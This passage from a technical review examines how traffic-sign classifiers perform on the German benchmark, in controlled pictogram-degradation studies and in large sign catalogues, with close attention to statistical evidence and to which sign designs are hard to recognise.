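| Unique shapes | 2,040 | 68 | 16 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Warnings | 2,790 | 93 | 26 | 22 | 55 | 175 |
| All signs | 12,630 | 421 | 68 | 98 | 213 | 545 |

The committee's ranking of six sign groups is based on 68 errors, and three of the groups had one or two errors each. One more error would have lowered the derestriction group's accuracy from 99.72% to 99.44%, below that of the speed-limit group.

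The images are also not independent. The 12,630 test images make up 421 tracks, each with 30 photographs of the same sign. (*Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows*, which uses the tracks as sequences, reports 419.) Photographs in a track share the sign's dirt, tilt and surroundings, and often its lighting, so a classifier that misreads one is likely to misread others. For many purposes, the number of signs is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of images.

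If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the other prohibitions, treating the 1,500 images as independent would give a limit of 0.2%. If the classifier always got either all or none of the images of a physical sign right, there would be only 50 trials and the limit would be 6%. The actual amount of evidence is between these two cases, because images within a track vary.

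The contrast between warnings and other prohibitions also depends on whether the errors were independent. The committee made 26 errors on warnings and one on other prohibitions. If the two groups were equally hard and all 27 errors were independent, at most one error would fall among the other prohibitions about once in 7,000 attempts. If the errors instead came from only six physical signs, five of them warnings, equally hard groups would leave at most one of the six among the other prohibitions 31% of the time. The number six is hypothetical, but the diamond sign alone accounted for at least 11 errors, so the errors were certainly clustered to some extent.

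Errors on a single sign can change how the groups rank. Without the errors on the overexposed diamond, the committee's accuracy on unique shapes would rise from 99.22% to at least 99.75%, moving the group from fifth place to third. If the committee had misread all 30 images of one more prohibition sign, its accuracy on that group would have fallen from 99.93% to 97.93%, the lowest of the six. The multi-scale network's 50 errors on mandatory signs could all come from two signs misread in most of their images.

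Stallkamp and colleagues report that the committee beat the best person by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.014). Their test compares the two answers to each image and assumes that the images are independent. The difference was 30 errors, the number of images in a single track, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

The linear classifier and the random forest each made around 500 errors, and both did much worse on warnings than on unique shapes. Accuracy on warnings was below average for all four classifiers and, narrowly, for the best person. This agreement is better evidence that warnings are difficult than the committee's results alone, although all the methods were tested on the same 93 warning signs, and the same bad photographs would have made those signs harder for all of them.

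The number of images per class also varies widely, from 210 to 2,250 according to *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition based on enhanced LeNet-5*. Every class had at least nine tracks, or 270 images in total, so the figure of 210 can only refer to the training set. That leaves about two physical signs for testing in the rarest classes, so their per-class accuracy is almost meaningless. Frequency can't explain why the committee did better on mandatory signs than on speed limits, since speed limits had more than twice as many images. Having few images could well have lowered its accuracy on derestriction signs, though.

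Finally, the researchers' choice of images excluded some of the hardest cases. They recorded no night driving, which excludes headlight glare and the grainy images that cameras take in the dark. A track of 30 images at 25 images a second lasts 1.2 seconds, so the benchmark has no signs that the camera saw for less time, for example because a lorry was in the way. The rule of nine tracks removed 27 of the 70 classes, all rare on the roads the researchers drove. Classifiers tend to do worse on rare classes, so results on the remaining 43 probably overstate how well they recognise German signs as a whole.

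The crops were also unusually good because human annotators drew them, whereas a car relies on a detector that may place its rectangle badly. The committee misclassified two images that people found easy, because an inaccurate annotation had left the sign off-centre in each.

### Accuracy since 2012

A network from the University of Seville leads the benchmark's own list of submitted entries, GTSRB's *Results*, with 99.71%, followed by the 2011 committee. Researchers have published higher scores elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories* (Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes, 2022) reported 99.85%, or about 19 errors, for a combination of three small networks, one trained on real photographs, one on artificial images and one on both.

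The researchers also found that unfamiliar versions of a sign caused some of the remaining errors. German 30 km/h signs, for instance, exist in older and newer designs, and 120 km/h signs vary slightly by manufacturer. When the researchers added artificial images of versions that were missing or rare in the training photographs, errors fell in every class that received them. On a Belgian dataset, most of their networks misread the same six images, which were easy to see but showed designs missing from that class's training images. After the researchers added those designs, the networks classified every image in the class correctly.

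Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, trained ConvNeXt-Small, a standard modern network, to 99.9% accuracy on the benchmark's photographs. On computer-generated pictures of the same 43 classes, with simulated dirt, wear, shadows, motion blur and camera noise, the network's accuracy dropped to between 87% and 89%, depending on the rendering method. The drop probably occurred because the generated pictures contain a wider range of conditions than the benchmark's ten hours of daytime driving. Their artificial look may explain some of it, but networks trained on the generated pictures scored about 98% on the real photographs, so the two kinds of image can't be very different.

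*Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion for Real-Time Traffic Sign Recognition in Adverse Environments* (Devgan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores that are not comparable with the committee's 99.46%. The first, 99.43%, is the average over five random splits of the data, each with 80% of the images for training and 20% for validation. The paper does not mention keeping images of the same sign together in these splits. If neighbouring images from the same track end up on both sides of a split, the network is partly tested on signs it has already seen, and the score comes out too high. The second, 94.3%, is for the full network and comes from a table on the effect of removing parts of it.

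It is unclear whether the order of the groups has stayed the same, because Sielemann and colleagues and the official results list give only overall accuracy. Even a breakdown by class or group would now settle little, since an accuracy of 99.9% leaves about 13 errors in the whole test set. If all groups were equally hard, we would expect four of those errors among the speed limits, three among the warnings, one or two among the other prohibitions and probably none among the derestriction signs. With so few errors in each group, one badly lit sign could change the order completely.

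## Experiments that degrade sign images in controlled steps

Road photographs such as those in the German benchmark mix the effects of a sign's design with those of rarity and lighting. Researchers can isolate the effect of design by putting different pictograms into the same photograph, degrading every version in the same way and counting the errors. Because the images are artificial, the error rates are only a limited guide to how a car would perform on the road.

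### Same photograph, different pictogram

*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, by Alexander Maletzky, Stefan Thumfart and Christoph Wruß, tested three sets of pictograms: the current Austrian ones, the current German ones and a set proposed for Austria. The proposed set is meant to be easier for people to read, in part because it avoids thin lines and small patches of ink. The researchers wanted to know whether software could read it too.

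The researchers chose 24 classes, 18 prohibition signs and six warnings, excluding speed limits. Four of the classes do not exist in Germany, so they made or borrowed pictograms for them. They started from photographs of 14 signs on Austrian highways, seven round and seven triangular, and mirrored each one to double the number. A program then replaced the pictogram in each image with every other one used on signs of that shape, matching the colours and viewing angle. This gave 14 pictures of every class. From each picture the researchers made 250 damaged versions, 50 at each of five severity levels.

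The severity level sets only the resolution. The program shrinks the picture and then enlarges it to 64 by 64 pixels, which imitates distance. It also damages every image in one other way, picked at random from ten types that include noise, blur and rain.

Each design therefore had 84,000 images, 3,500 per class. The researchers ran the process three times, with new random damage each time, for a total of 756,000 images across the three designs. In each run, all three designs received exactly the same damage, down to the pattern of the rain. Because every class had the same number of images, frequency can't explain why some were harder.

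The researchers trained 108 models using two networks, one designed for traffic signs and the other a small version of ResNet, a common general-purpose network. They trained each network on each design six times per repetition, once for each of the five severity levels and once for all levels combined. The results below are for the traffic-sign network except where ResNet is named.

All the test images of prohibition signs come from one photograph and its mirror image, and all the test images of warning signs come from another. Comparisons between two prohibitions are fair because both appear on the same photographed sign. A difference between prohibitions and warnings may come from the photographs rather than the sign classes.

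### Hard and easy classes

The table gives the accuracy for selected current Austrian signs. Each figure for a single level is based on 300 test images, and each figure in the last column is based on 1,500.

| Sign | Mildest level | Harshest level | One model for all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axle weight limit | 99.67% | 97.33% | 99.67% |
| No cycles or mopeds | 99.67% | 95.00% | 99.40% |
| No cycles | 99.00% | 96.33% | 99.27% |
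| Warning: children | 99.00% | 95.67% | 99.00% |
| No overtaking by lorries | 100.00% | 96.33% | 98.80% |
| No lorries | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.47% |
| No mopeds | 99.00% | 89.67% | 98.33% |
| No buses | 100.00% | 93.67% | 98.13% |
| Warning: cyclist crossing | 98.33% | 92.67% | 98.07% |
| No overtaking | 99.00% | 93.33% | 97.87% |
| Warning: pedestrian crossing | 98.00% | 93.33% | 97.40% |
| All 24 classes | 99.58% | 94.75% | 98.89% |

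The pedestrian-crossing sign came last, the "no overtaking" sign second from last, and the cyclist-crossing sign third from last. The models most often mistook "no overtaking" for the ban on animal-drawn vehicles, even though one of its two cars is red. Both signs show two shapes side by side in a ring, which may be all that remains visible at low resolution.

Accuracy on "no mopeds" fell the most as resolution dropped, by more than nine points between the mildest and harshest levels. When the models misread it, they usually chose "no cycles". They made the opposite mistake less often, and accuracy on "no cycles" fell by less than three points, compared with nearly five for the average class. Thin lines alone evidently don't make a sign more sensitive to lost resolution, since the lorry and bus bans lost more accuracy than the bicycle ban, even though a bicycle is made of thinner lines.

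The other designs complicate this. With German pictograms, "no cycles" fell from 99.67% to 91.33%, more than "no lorries" did and about as much as "no buses" (100% to 92.00%). These silhouettes don't consistently support the prediction that fine detail fails first, but they don't refute it either, because the comparison required signs with equally close neighbours, and the bicycle, lorry and bus each have different neighbours.

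The study more clearly supports the prediction that the gap between easy and hard classes widens as conditions get worse. The next table compares the six easiest and six hardest current Austrian signs, ranked by the results of the models trained on all levels.

| Severity level | Errors, six easiest | Errors, six hardest | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 4.3 |
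| 2 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 7.1% | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The gap between hard and easy signs grows at every step. The ratio shrinks overall, as the distance-and-spread formula predicts. Its rise at level 2 means little because the easy signs had only four errors at each of the first two levels. Ranking the classes by their own results exaggerates the gap, perhaps most at the harsh levels, where most errors occur. Even at the harshest level, the models do far better than guessing, so the experiment can't show whether the gap eventually closes.

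The researchers trained a separate set of models for each level, so each row of that table comes from different models. A car would use the same model for near and distant signs. The models trained on all levels together averaged 98.89%, compared with 97.88% for the five separate sets, so they made about half as many errors. Maletzky and colleagues suggest that training on sharper images helps a model recognize coarse ones. The combined models also had five times as many training images, which may be the simpler explanation. Either way, the nine-point drop for "no mopeds" is probably larger than it would be with a single well-trained model.

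### What a new drawing changes

The study applied the same damage to all designs, so it can show how much of a sign's difficulty comes from its drawing. The first figure in each cell is for the traffic-sign network and the second is for ResNet. Both networks were trained on all levels.

| Sign | Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: pedestrian crossing | 97.40% / 97.53% | 99.27% / 99.00% | 99.20% / 99.53% |
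| Warning: cyclist crossing | 98.07% / 98.53% | 98.60% / 98.60% | 98.67% / 98.13% |
| No overtaking | 97.87% / 97.73% | 98.13% / 97.93% | 97.53% / 96.27% |
| No mopeds | 98.33% / 97.20% | 97.87% / 97.67% | 98.67% / 97.33% |
| No motorcycles | 98.80% / 98.47% | 97.00% / 95.87% | 99.07% / 97.47% |
| No cycles | 99.27% / 99.40% | 98.60% / 98.47% | 98.20% / 98.80% |
| All 24 classes | 98.89% / 98.48% | 98.68% / 98.45% | 98.85% / 98.23% |

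The proposed design moved the pedestrian-crossing sign from last place to second for the traffic-sign network and reduced errors on that sign from 39 to 11 out of 1,500. With the current design, 28 of the 39 errors were confusions with the cyclist-crossing sign. The proposed design reduced these to four.

Maletzky and colleagues link the improvement to the stripes of the zebra crossing. The models did not use the stripes in the current Austrian signs, which are small, thin patches that soon vanish as resolution drops, but they did use the much bolder stripes in the proposed signs. This is the study's best evidence that thin lines cause errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stripes, because the designer also redrew the rest of the picture. The cyclist-crossing sign has stripes too, so bolder stripes alone don't obviously explain how the models told the two signs apart.

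The proposed "no motorcycles" sign was harder to classify, and models trained on it often mistook it for "no mopeds". Unlike the German sign, it has no rider, and its motorcycle faces the same way as the moped, whereas the one on the current Austrian sign faces the opposite way. Simplifying a drawing can make it harder to classify if it removes a feature that distinguished it from a similar sign.

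Gains and losses of this kind nearly cancelled out. The averages for the three designs differ by at most about a quarter of a point, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences (all p-values were above 0.09). With three repetitions per design, their test would miss small differences, but differences this small would hardly matter. They conclude that software can handle any of the designs once it has trained on them, and that signs should be designed for human readers.

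The design determines which sign group looks easier. For current Austrian signs, prohibitions average 99.0% and warnings 98.5%. For the proposed signs, the order reverses, with prohibitions at 98.6% and warnings at 98.9%. Both designs used the same two photographs, so the photographs can't have caused the reversal.

### Bicycles in the pictogram study

Three of the 24 classes contain a bicycle: the ban on cycles, the ban on cycles and mopeds, and the cyclist-crossing warning. With current Austrian pictograms, these three average 98.9%, the same as the average for all 24 classes. They also match the overall average with the proposed designs, and are only 0.2 points below it with German pictograms.

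"No cycles" ranged from first place (ResNet, current Austrian design) to 22nd (the traffic-sign network, German design). Most classes differ by so few errors that their exact rank means little. However, "no overtaking", a prohibition sign, was the most consistently difficult sign in the study, ranking 21st or lower out of 24 with every combination of design and network.

The study by Maletzky and colleagues doesn't settle the claim about bicycle-lane signs, because it left those signs out. The designer had supplied seven mandatory signs and four information signs, including signs for cycle tracks, footpaths and crossings. The researchers excluded all 11 because these signs mainly concern pedestrians and cyclists, and the study was about signs that matter to cars. The blue cycle-track disc would have been easy to include, and its result would have been more informative than the result for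 any of the three bicycle signs they tested.

The cyclist-crossing warning was also a common wrong answer, and all the models tended to give it when shown the children warning. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) similarly reports that a school-crossing sign was often misread as a cycles-crossing sign. In both pairs, the signs show thin-limbed figures inside the same red triangle. When a car displays a cyclist warning with no such sign present, the cyclist sign appears to be the problem, but the classifier has failed to recognize a different sign.

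### Pictograms from another country

The researchers next tested each model on a sign design that was not in its training data. A person who knows only Austrian signs would understand most German ones at once, but the models did much worse, as these results for the traffic-sign network trained on all levels show.

| Training design | Test design | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
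| Current Austrian | German | 83.94% | 15 |
| German | Current Austrian | 82.03% | 17 |
| Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | 80.18% | 19 |
| German | Proposed Austrian | 77.35% | 22 |
| Proposed Austrian | German | 75.33% | 23 |

When models trained on German signs classify current Austrian ones, four of the 24 classes account for nearly two thirds of the loss. The models did worst on the sign banning lorries with trailers, classifying only 17 of 1,500 images (1.13%) correctly. They often misclassified it as the plain lorry ban.

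This sign was of ordinary difficulty when its pictogram was familiar, scoring 98.33% in the German design and 99.07% in the current Austrian one. The Austrian pedestrian-crossing warning, the hardest sign for models trained on Austrian designs, still scored 85.47% with the German-trained models. An unfamiliar drawing can therefore make an easy class far harder than a normally difficult one, as the formula with a shifted centre predicted. The effect is also much larger than that of resolution, where going from the mildest to the harshest level lowered the average class's score by about five points.

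The German lorry-and-trailer sign shows the whole lorry, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. The German-trained models relied partly on the front of the lorry, which may be why they failed when it was missing. The models transferred better between the German and current Austrian sets than between the German and proposed Austrian sets, even though the proposed pictograms look more like the German ones to a human eye, especially in line width and detail. Maletzky and colleagues say that they have no explanation for this.

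Models trained on both countries' current designs scored 85.48% on the proposed Austrian signs, a few points more than models trained on only one. They still labelled 93.3% of the redrawn children warnings as cyclist crossings. The models exceeded 98% on each design only after training on all three. A country that redraws its signs would need carmakers to update their software, possibly by training it on synthetic images, since photographs of the new signs won't exist until the signs are up.

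### Where the models found their evidence

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the image mattered. This method starts from the score of the chosen class and works back through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The resulting heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to the score.

The models relied mainly on the pictogram and mostly ignored the sign's outer shape. That makes sense for this set of classes, because knowing the shape still leaves 18 candidates for a circle and six for a triangle. The models did use the border to distinguish "No cycles" from the cyclist-crossing warning, which both show a bicycle. The border and background would presumably matter even more if the set included the blue cycle-track disc.

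The models often needed only part of the pictogram. An Austrian sign that warns of wrong-way drivers shows one car at the top, two at the bottom and an arrow. The models did not use the top car and used hardly any of the arrow. The two lower cars were enough to distinguish the sign from the other 23. On the sign that bans cycles and mopeds, the models relied more on the moped than on the bicycle. Details that are enough to identify a sign among these classes may not be enough when more classes are added.

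These heatmaps are averages over correctly classified images, so they don't show what went wrong in the misclassified ones. The researchers treat their explanations as hypotheses that need further experiments.

Degrading an image can also change which parts of it a classifier relies on. Using the synthetic German signs described earlier, Sielemann and colleagues measured how much of the positive evidence for a classification lay on the sign rather than its surroundings. The share fell from 0.74 without motion blur to 0.63 with medium blur and 0.58 with strong blur. Their robustness score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.88 and then 0.84. The classifier apparently used more of the background as the sign became less clear, which could make it less dependable on an unfamiliar street. These figures are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether signs with fine pictograms lost more.

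### Weather, blur and combined damage

Most other controlled tests vary the damage more than the pictogram study, but report results by condition. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built *CURE-TSR* by cropping more than two million sign images from Belgian street video and scenes made with a game engine. The dataset has 14 types of sign, including "bicycle", and 12 kinds of damage at five levels. They trained several simple classifiers on undamaged Belgian images and tested them on 3,334 images for each kind and level of damage.

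Lens blur, general blur and overexposure each lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27 points at the harshest level. Video compression errors, which shift parts of the picture out of place, lowered it by at least 30 points at the mildest level and 46 at the harshest. Darkening lowered accuracy by only a few points, because the software evened out the brightness before classification. Removing colour lowered accuracy by at least 10 points for methods that used colour or edge directions, but had almost no effect on those that worked on grey images. Temel and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls most when the sign's structure is removed or displaced. This agrees with the argument from optics, but the results are averaged over all 14 sign types, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for the bicycle sign than for the stop sign.

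One side result shows how much the choice of classes matters. When the researchers added mirrored and upside-down images to the training set, a common way to add variety, accuracy fell by 6.78%, which they attribute mainly to the signs' asymmetry. "No left turn" and "no right turn" are both on the list, and a mirrored copy of one looks like the other but carries the wrong label.

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a small neural network and newer training methods on this dataset. Trained only on clean images, the network classified fewer than 70% of signs correctly in the heaviest snow and 57.9% in the heaviest rain. A popular method that mixes generic distortions into the training images lowered accuracy in the heaviest rain to 29.7%. The best result in that rain was 70.2%, from a network trained on realistic artificial rain at level 2. It beat networks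 trained at level 5, so training on the worst conditions isn't always the best preparation for them.

The researchers also measured calibration error, the average difference between a network's predicted probability and its accuracy. It exceeded 30 percentage points in the heaviest snow and rain for the network trained on clean images. Such networks are often overconfident, so a car can't rely on getting a low score when rain has made a sign unreadable. The network was tiny by current standards, and its input images were only 32 by 32 pixels. A production system should do better, but it would need its own calibration test.

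Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, applied a stricter measure to two networks trained on the German benchmark. They searched a range of damage to each image for any version that the network misread, rather than testing one damaged copy. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which they found no misread version. For example, an image passes the rotation test only if the network reads it correctly at every angle they tried.

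Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They scored much lower when brightness changed unevenly across the sign, as happens with shadows and reflections, and very low for stickers. The researchers also found clusters of failures in direct sunlight. The more accurate network was not always more robust. Under tiny changes spread across all pixels, about half the images passed for the network with 97.4% accuracy, but almost none passed for the one with 99.0%.

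Combinations were harder than single changes. Shifting the image gave a score of 94.7%, rescaling it 93.0%, and doing both 85.5%. With failure rates of 5.3% and 7.0% for the single changes, at most 12.3% of images failed either test. The combined test failed 14.5%, so at least 2.2% of the images failed only when both changes were applied. Tests that apply one kind of damage at a time will miss these cases. Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' systems to be more robust than their own, which they trained with very limited resources.

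### Simulated camera failures

A faulty camera can produce a bad image of a clean sign in good weather. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) catalogued the ways a vehicle camera can fail and found that even slight damage to the image can change a self-driving program's decisions. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (2022), Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues applied 13 kinds of failure, in 103 versions, to German, Italian and Belgian sign images. They compared networks that classify a single image against systems that combine three images of the same sign.

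The table shows how many percentage points performance fell under the worst version of each failure. The single-image figures are for whichever network handled the failure best, and the three-image figures are for the best system built on one network.

| Failure | German, one image | German, three images | Belgian, one image | Belgian, three images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered noise | 57.4 | 37.7 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
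| Broken lens | 52.5 | 11.2 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Wrong brightness | 40.2 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Ice on the lens | 26.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| Loss of colour | 13.2 | 0.7 | 39.9 | 35.3 |
| Blur | 4.8 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Combining images helped a lot with the German signs but very little with the Belgian ones. The German images are successive views from an approaching car, while the Belgian ones are simultaneous views from different cameras. This may explain the contrast, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Some of the brightness settings were so extreme that people might not have recognised the signs either.

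Atif and colleagues sorted the signs into nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, so confusing two similar signs often doesn't count as an error. This probably explains why blur did so little damage to the German results, since a blurred pictogram doesn't matter much when the classifier only has to recognise the kind of sign. Colour helps to separate broad categories, and losing it hurt the results far more than blur did in both datasets. The type of degradation that does the most damage therefore depends on whether the classifier has to identify a sign's broad category or its exact class.

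### From artificial damage to real roads

These experiments can't give a sign's failure rate on the road, because nobody knows how often each condition occurs. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) makes this point about corruption tests in general, which usually average accuracy over the kinds of damage the researchers chose. "No mopeds", for example, had an error rate of 1% at the mildest level and 10.3% at the harshest. Its overall error rate would be about 1.5% if 5% of a car's images were at the harshest level and the rest at the mildest, but about 5.7% if half were at the harshest.

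These experiments degrade every sign class equally, which allows a fair comparison of the pictograms but deliberately removes differences in placement. A cycle-track sign may stand beside a path, at an angle to the road and behind parked vans, while an overtaking ban on a main road faces the driver unobstructed. Such differences could affect recognition more than any difference between the pictograms.

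Results also depend on how researchers add the damage. Atif and colleagues put scratches and ice directly onto cropped pictures of signs. On a real car, a scratch stays in one place in the camera's view while the sign moves through that view, so the scratch may miss the sign in some images of a track. Temel and colleagues instead damaged whole video scenes before cropping out the signs. In their tests, more dirt on the lens did not always lower accuracy, because the added dirt often missed the sign.

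Maletzky and colleagues mention that a sign's reflective surface can make bright areas seem to spread into dark ones, so that thin black lines shrink or disappear. They didn't simulate this effect, which would presumably blur a bicycle symbol more than a lorry symbol, so their results may understate how much fine detail hinders recognition at night. They also didn't vary the viewing angle beyond what the original photographs contained. All of these tests cover only classification, so they leave out signs that a car fails to detect in fog or darkness.

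## Bicycle signs and other varied designs in large sign catalogues

Neither the German benchmark nor the Austrian pictogram study tested a bicycle-lane sign. Catalogues with hundreds of classes are more likely to include one. They also contain direction signs, town signs and other designs that vary from one example to the next, so they can help show whether a sign is hard to recognise because it is complicated or because it varies or is rare.

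### How the catalogues differ

*Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (Tabernik and Skočaj, 2019) used photographs that the company DFG Consulting had taken for an inventory of Slovenian road signs. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) used images cut from street-view panoramas of five Chinese cities. Ertler and colleagues sampled photographs from around the world that members of the public had uploaded to Mapillary. Zhao and colleagues combined these three collections with a Russian one and many others to make the 2026 dataset TS-1M.

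| Catalogue | Region | Classes | Labelled sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFG | Slovenia | 200 | 13,239 |
| TT100K | China | 45 used in tests | about 30,000 |
| RTSD | Russia | 156 | 104,358 |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | 313 | 206,388 |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,558 |

The larger catalogues contain less variety than the last column suggests. RTSD consists of video frames, and Ertler and colleagues count only 15,630 physical signs in it, or about seven images of each. About 293,000 of the TS-1M images are artificially altered copies of other images. In the Mapillary set, only 66,138 of the 206,388 signs belong to one of the 313 classes, and the rest have no class label that a classifier could learn.

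The choice of classes also affects how hard a catalogue is. Ertler and colleagues selected and grouped their classes so that no two would overlap in appearance or meaning, which may have removed some of the closest look-alikes. Zhu and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 100 examples, so their results cover only signs that are common in Chinese cities. They released a second set of labels with more classes in 2021. The Slovenian catalogue requires only 20 examples per class.

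### Direct evidence on bicycle-lane signs

Direct comparisons between bicycle-lane signs and prohibition signs are scarce. TS-1M has a bicycle-lane class and 91 prohibition classes, but Zhao and colleagues report only overall results and averages across classes, not accuracy for individual classes or groups.

In Zhao and colleagues' road trial, a test car drove 1.4 km around a university campus, and the software placed 34 signs on a map. It labelled one as a bicycle lane and 12 as speed limits, parking bans or horn bans. The researchers list these labels but don't count errors, and the list leaves out any signs the software missed. Even if the bicycle-lane label was right, one success in one attempt shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 5%.

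Tabernik and Skočaj ranked all 200 Slovenian classes by how well their system detected and classified them. Among the best, they name circular prohibition signs, speed limits, triangular warnings and rectangular information signs. They don't mention a bicycle sign at either end of the ranking. They found that signs of fixed size and content generally did best. A blue cycle-track disc has both properties, so it should be one of the easier signs, but this is only a prediction.

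A single class's score in this catalogue would be weak evidence. The researchers put a quarter of each class's examples in the test set, which left the rarest classes with only five test examples each. If a system finds all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

There is even less evidence on painted bicycle markings because all five catalogues label signs rather than road markings. A useful test would have to report results for worn and partly covered markings separately.

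### Complexity and variation in 200 Slovenian classes

The Slovenian study explains more about which designs are hard. Its photographs show town and country roads by day, mostly in decent weather. The researchers ignored signs smaller than 30 pixels, and 80% of the rest were at least 50 pixels. They also put photographs taken within 50 m of each other in the same set, either training or test, so the system never trained on a sign used in the test.

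They used Mask R-CNN, a network that first proposes thousands of rectangles that might contain a sign and then classifies each one. They changed its training to give more weight to small signs and to examples it got wrong. They scored each class by *average precision* (AP). Lowering the minimum confidence for reporting a sign lets a detector find more of the signs (higher recall), but a smaller share of its reports tend to be right (lower precision). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a class reaches 100% only if the detector finds every sign and gives each one a higher confidence than any false alarm.

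The system averaged 95.5% over the 200 classes. It scored 100% on 108 classes, between 90% and 100% on 60, between 80% and 90% on 23, and below 80% on the remaining nine.

About 30% of the classes vary a lot in proportions, colour, text or numbers, and most of the classes with the worst results were in this group. They included town signs, several kinds of direction sign, electronic signs that show drivers their speed, and traffic mirrors. Mirrors are the extreme case, since their appearance depends on the street they reflect.

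However, the system did very well on some highly variable signs. Large direction signs with a separate panel for each lane differ in size, proportions and place names, yet the system gave a high score even to one with a completely different colour combination. It also did well on arrow-shaped direction signs, including a heavily cropped one, and on grey direction signs, which often stand in several rows close together.

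The likely reason is that the system did not have to read them. It only had to report "large direction sign with separate lanes", and the layout is enough for that because the label doesn't depend on which towns the sign lists. A car that had to follow the same sign to a particular town would face a much harder task, because it would need to read the names.

Tabernik and Skočaj also looked at three signs on which their system did badly even though the signs always look the same. The worst was a lane-merger sign, with an AP of 57%. The system found four of the five test examples but also reported four false ones, which were all real signs of another class, identical except for a distance printed underneath. It had also given them the correct label, so a rule that keeps only the higher-scoring of two overlapping labels would have removed the errors. The system missed two of six train-crossing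 signs; both were very small, and one was seen from a wide angle. It also missed three of 11 road-works signs, most of them small and one largely hidden.

The table compares these cases, with an informal judgement of how complicated each drawing is.

| Sign | Drawing | Variation within class | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular warnings | Often detailed | Low | Many among the best | The picture is always the same |
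| Direction signs with separate lanes | Very detailed | High | Good | The layout identifies the class |
| Traffic mirrors | Plain frame | Very high | Among the worst | The reflection changes |
| Lane merger | Simple | Low | Worst of the fixed signs | Nearly identical class |
| Train crossing | Simple | Low | Poor | Small signs, one at an angle |
| Road works | Fairly detailed | Low | Poor | Small signs, one mostly hidden |

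Variation within a class is a better guide to failure in this study than the complexity of the drawing, which does not predict it. That variation matters mainly when the part that varies also identifies the sign. The three signs with fixed designs failed because they looked like another class or because the photographs were bad. For a bicycle-lane sign, the thin lines of the bicycle may therefore matter less than whether the catalogue also has a class for shared paths and how far from the road the sign usually stands. However, the study is a weak test of fine detail because it excluded the smallest signs and the worst weather.

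Nearly all the misses occurred at the classification stage. The first stage proposed a rectangle for almost every sign, but the complete system still missed 3.5% of the signs, even when it accepted very low scores. The first stage can propose thousands of rectangles per photograph, so it has many chances to cover a sign. Its high coverage therefore doesn't mean detection is solved, since the difficult step is deciding which rectangles contain a sign.

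The same researchers tested their system on ten classes of Swedish sign, and "no stopping", a prohibition sign, scored lowest. Its AP was 83.9%, compared with 96.5% for "no parking" and 99.8% for the mandatory "pass on the right" sign. The system found every no-stopping sign, but 13% of its no-stopping detections were false alarms. Those percentages are consistent with 13 test signs and two false alarms, so the low ranking is based on very few examples. The unmodified version of the same network scored 95.4% on this class.

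### A million images from many countries

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 networks from three families on TS-1M. The ten classic networks had learned to recognise everyday objects from labelled photographs before they were trained on signs. The five self-supervised networks had first learned from unlabelled photographs, for example by filling in hidden patches of an image (MAE and SimMIM) or by recognising that two altered copies of an image show the same thing. The four vision-language models had learned from images paired with text.

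The next table gives results for seven of them. The second column averages the per-class accuracies, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Small crops are those below 30 by 30 pixels. The last column shows accuracy on datasets the researchers kept out of training.

| Network | All images | Average of classes | Small crops | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (classic) | 92.60% | 86.33% | 87.68% | 89.00% |
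| ConvNeXt (classic) | 94.28% | 90.86% | 90.88% | 91.42% |
| MAE (self-supervised) | 91.60% | 87.00% | 83.32% | 87.60% |
| SimMIM (self-supervised) | 94.03% | 89.35% | 90.00% | 90.83% |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 95.33% | 90.84% | 93.13% | 93.51% |
| BLIP (vision-language) | 94.48% | 89.49% | 91.75% | 89.97% |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 94.06% | 86.77% | 89.26% | 90.41% |

CLIP had the highest accuracy in every image-based test, but the model families' results overlap a good deal. ConvNeXt, a classic network from 2022, was within about a point of CLIP across all images and matched it when accuracy was averaged over classes. MAE did worse than the much older ResNet50 on every measure except that average.

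The first two columns differ by three to eight points for all 19 networks, so accuracy per image hides many weak classes. On small crops, the difference was larger for 17 of the 19. For ResNet50 it grew from 6.3 to 10.0 points because the class average fell to 77.68%. This roughly fits the prediction that poor images widen the gap between easy and hard classes, although the small crops may also come from a different mix of classes and countries.

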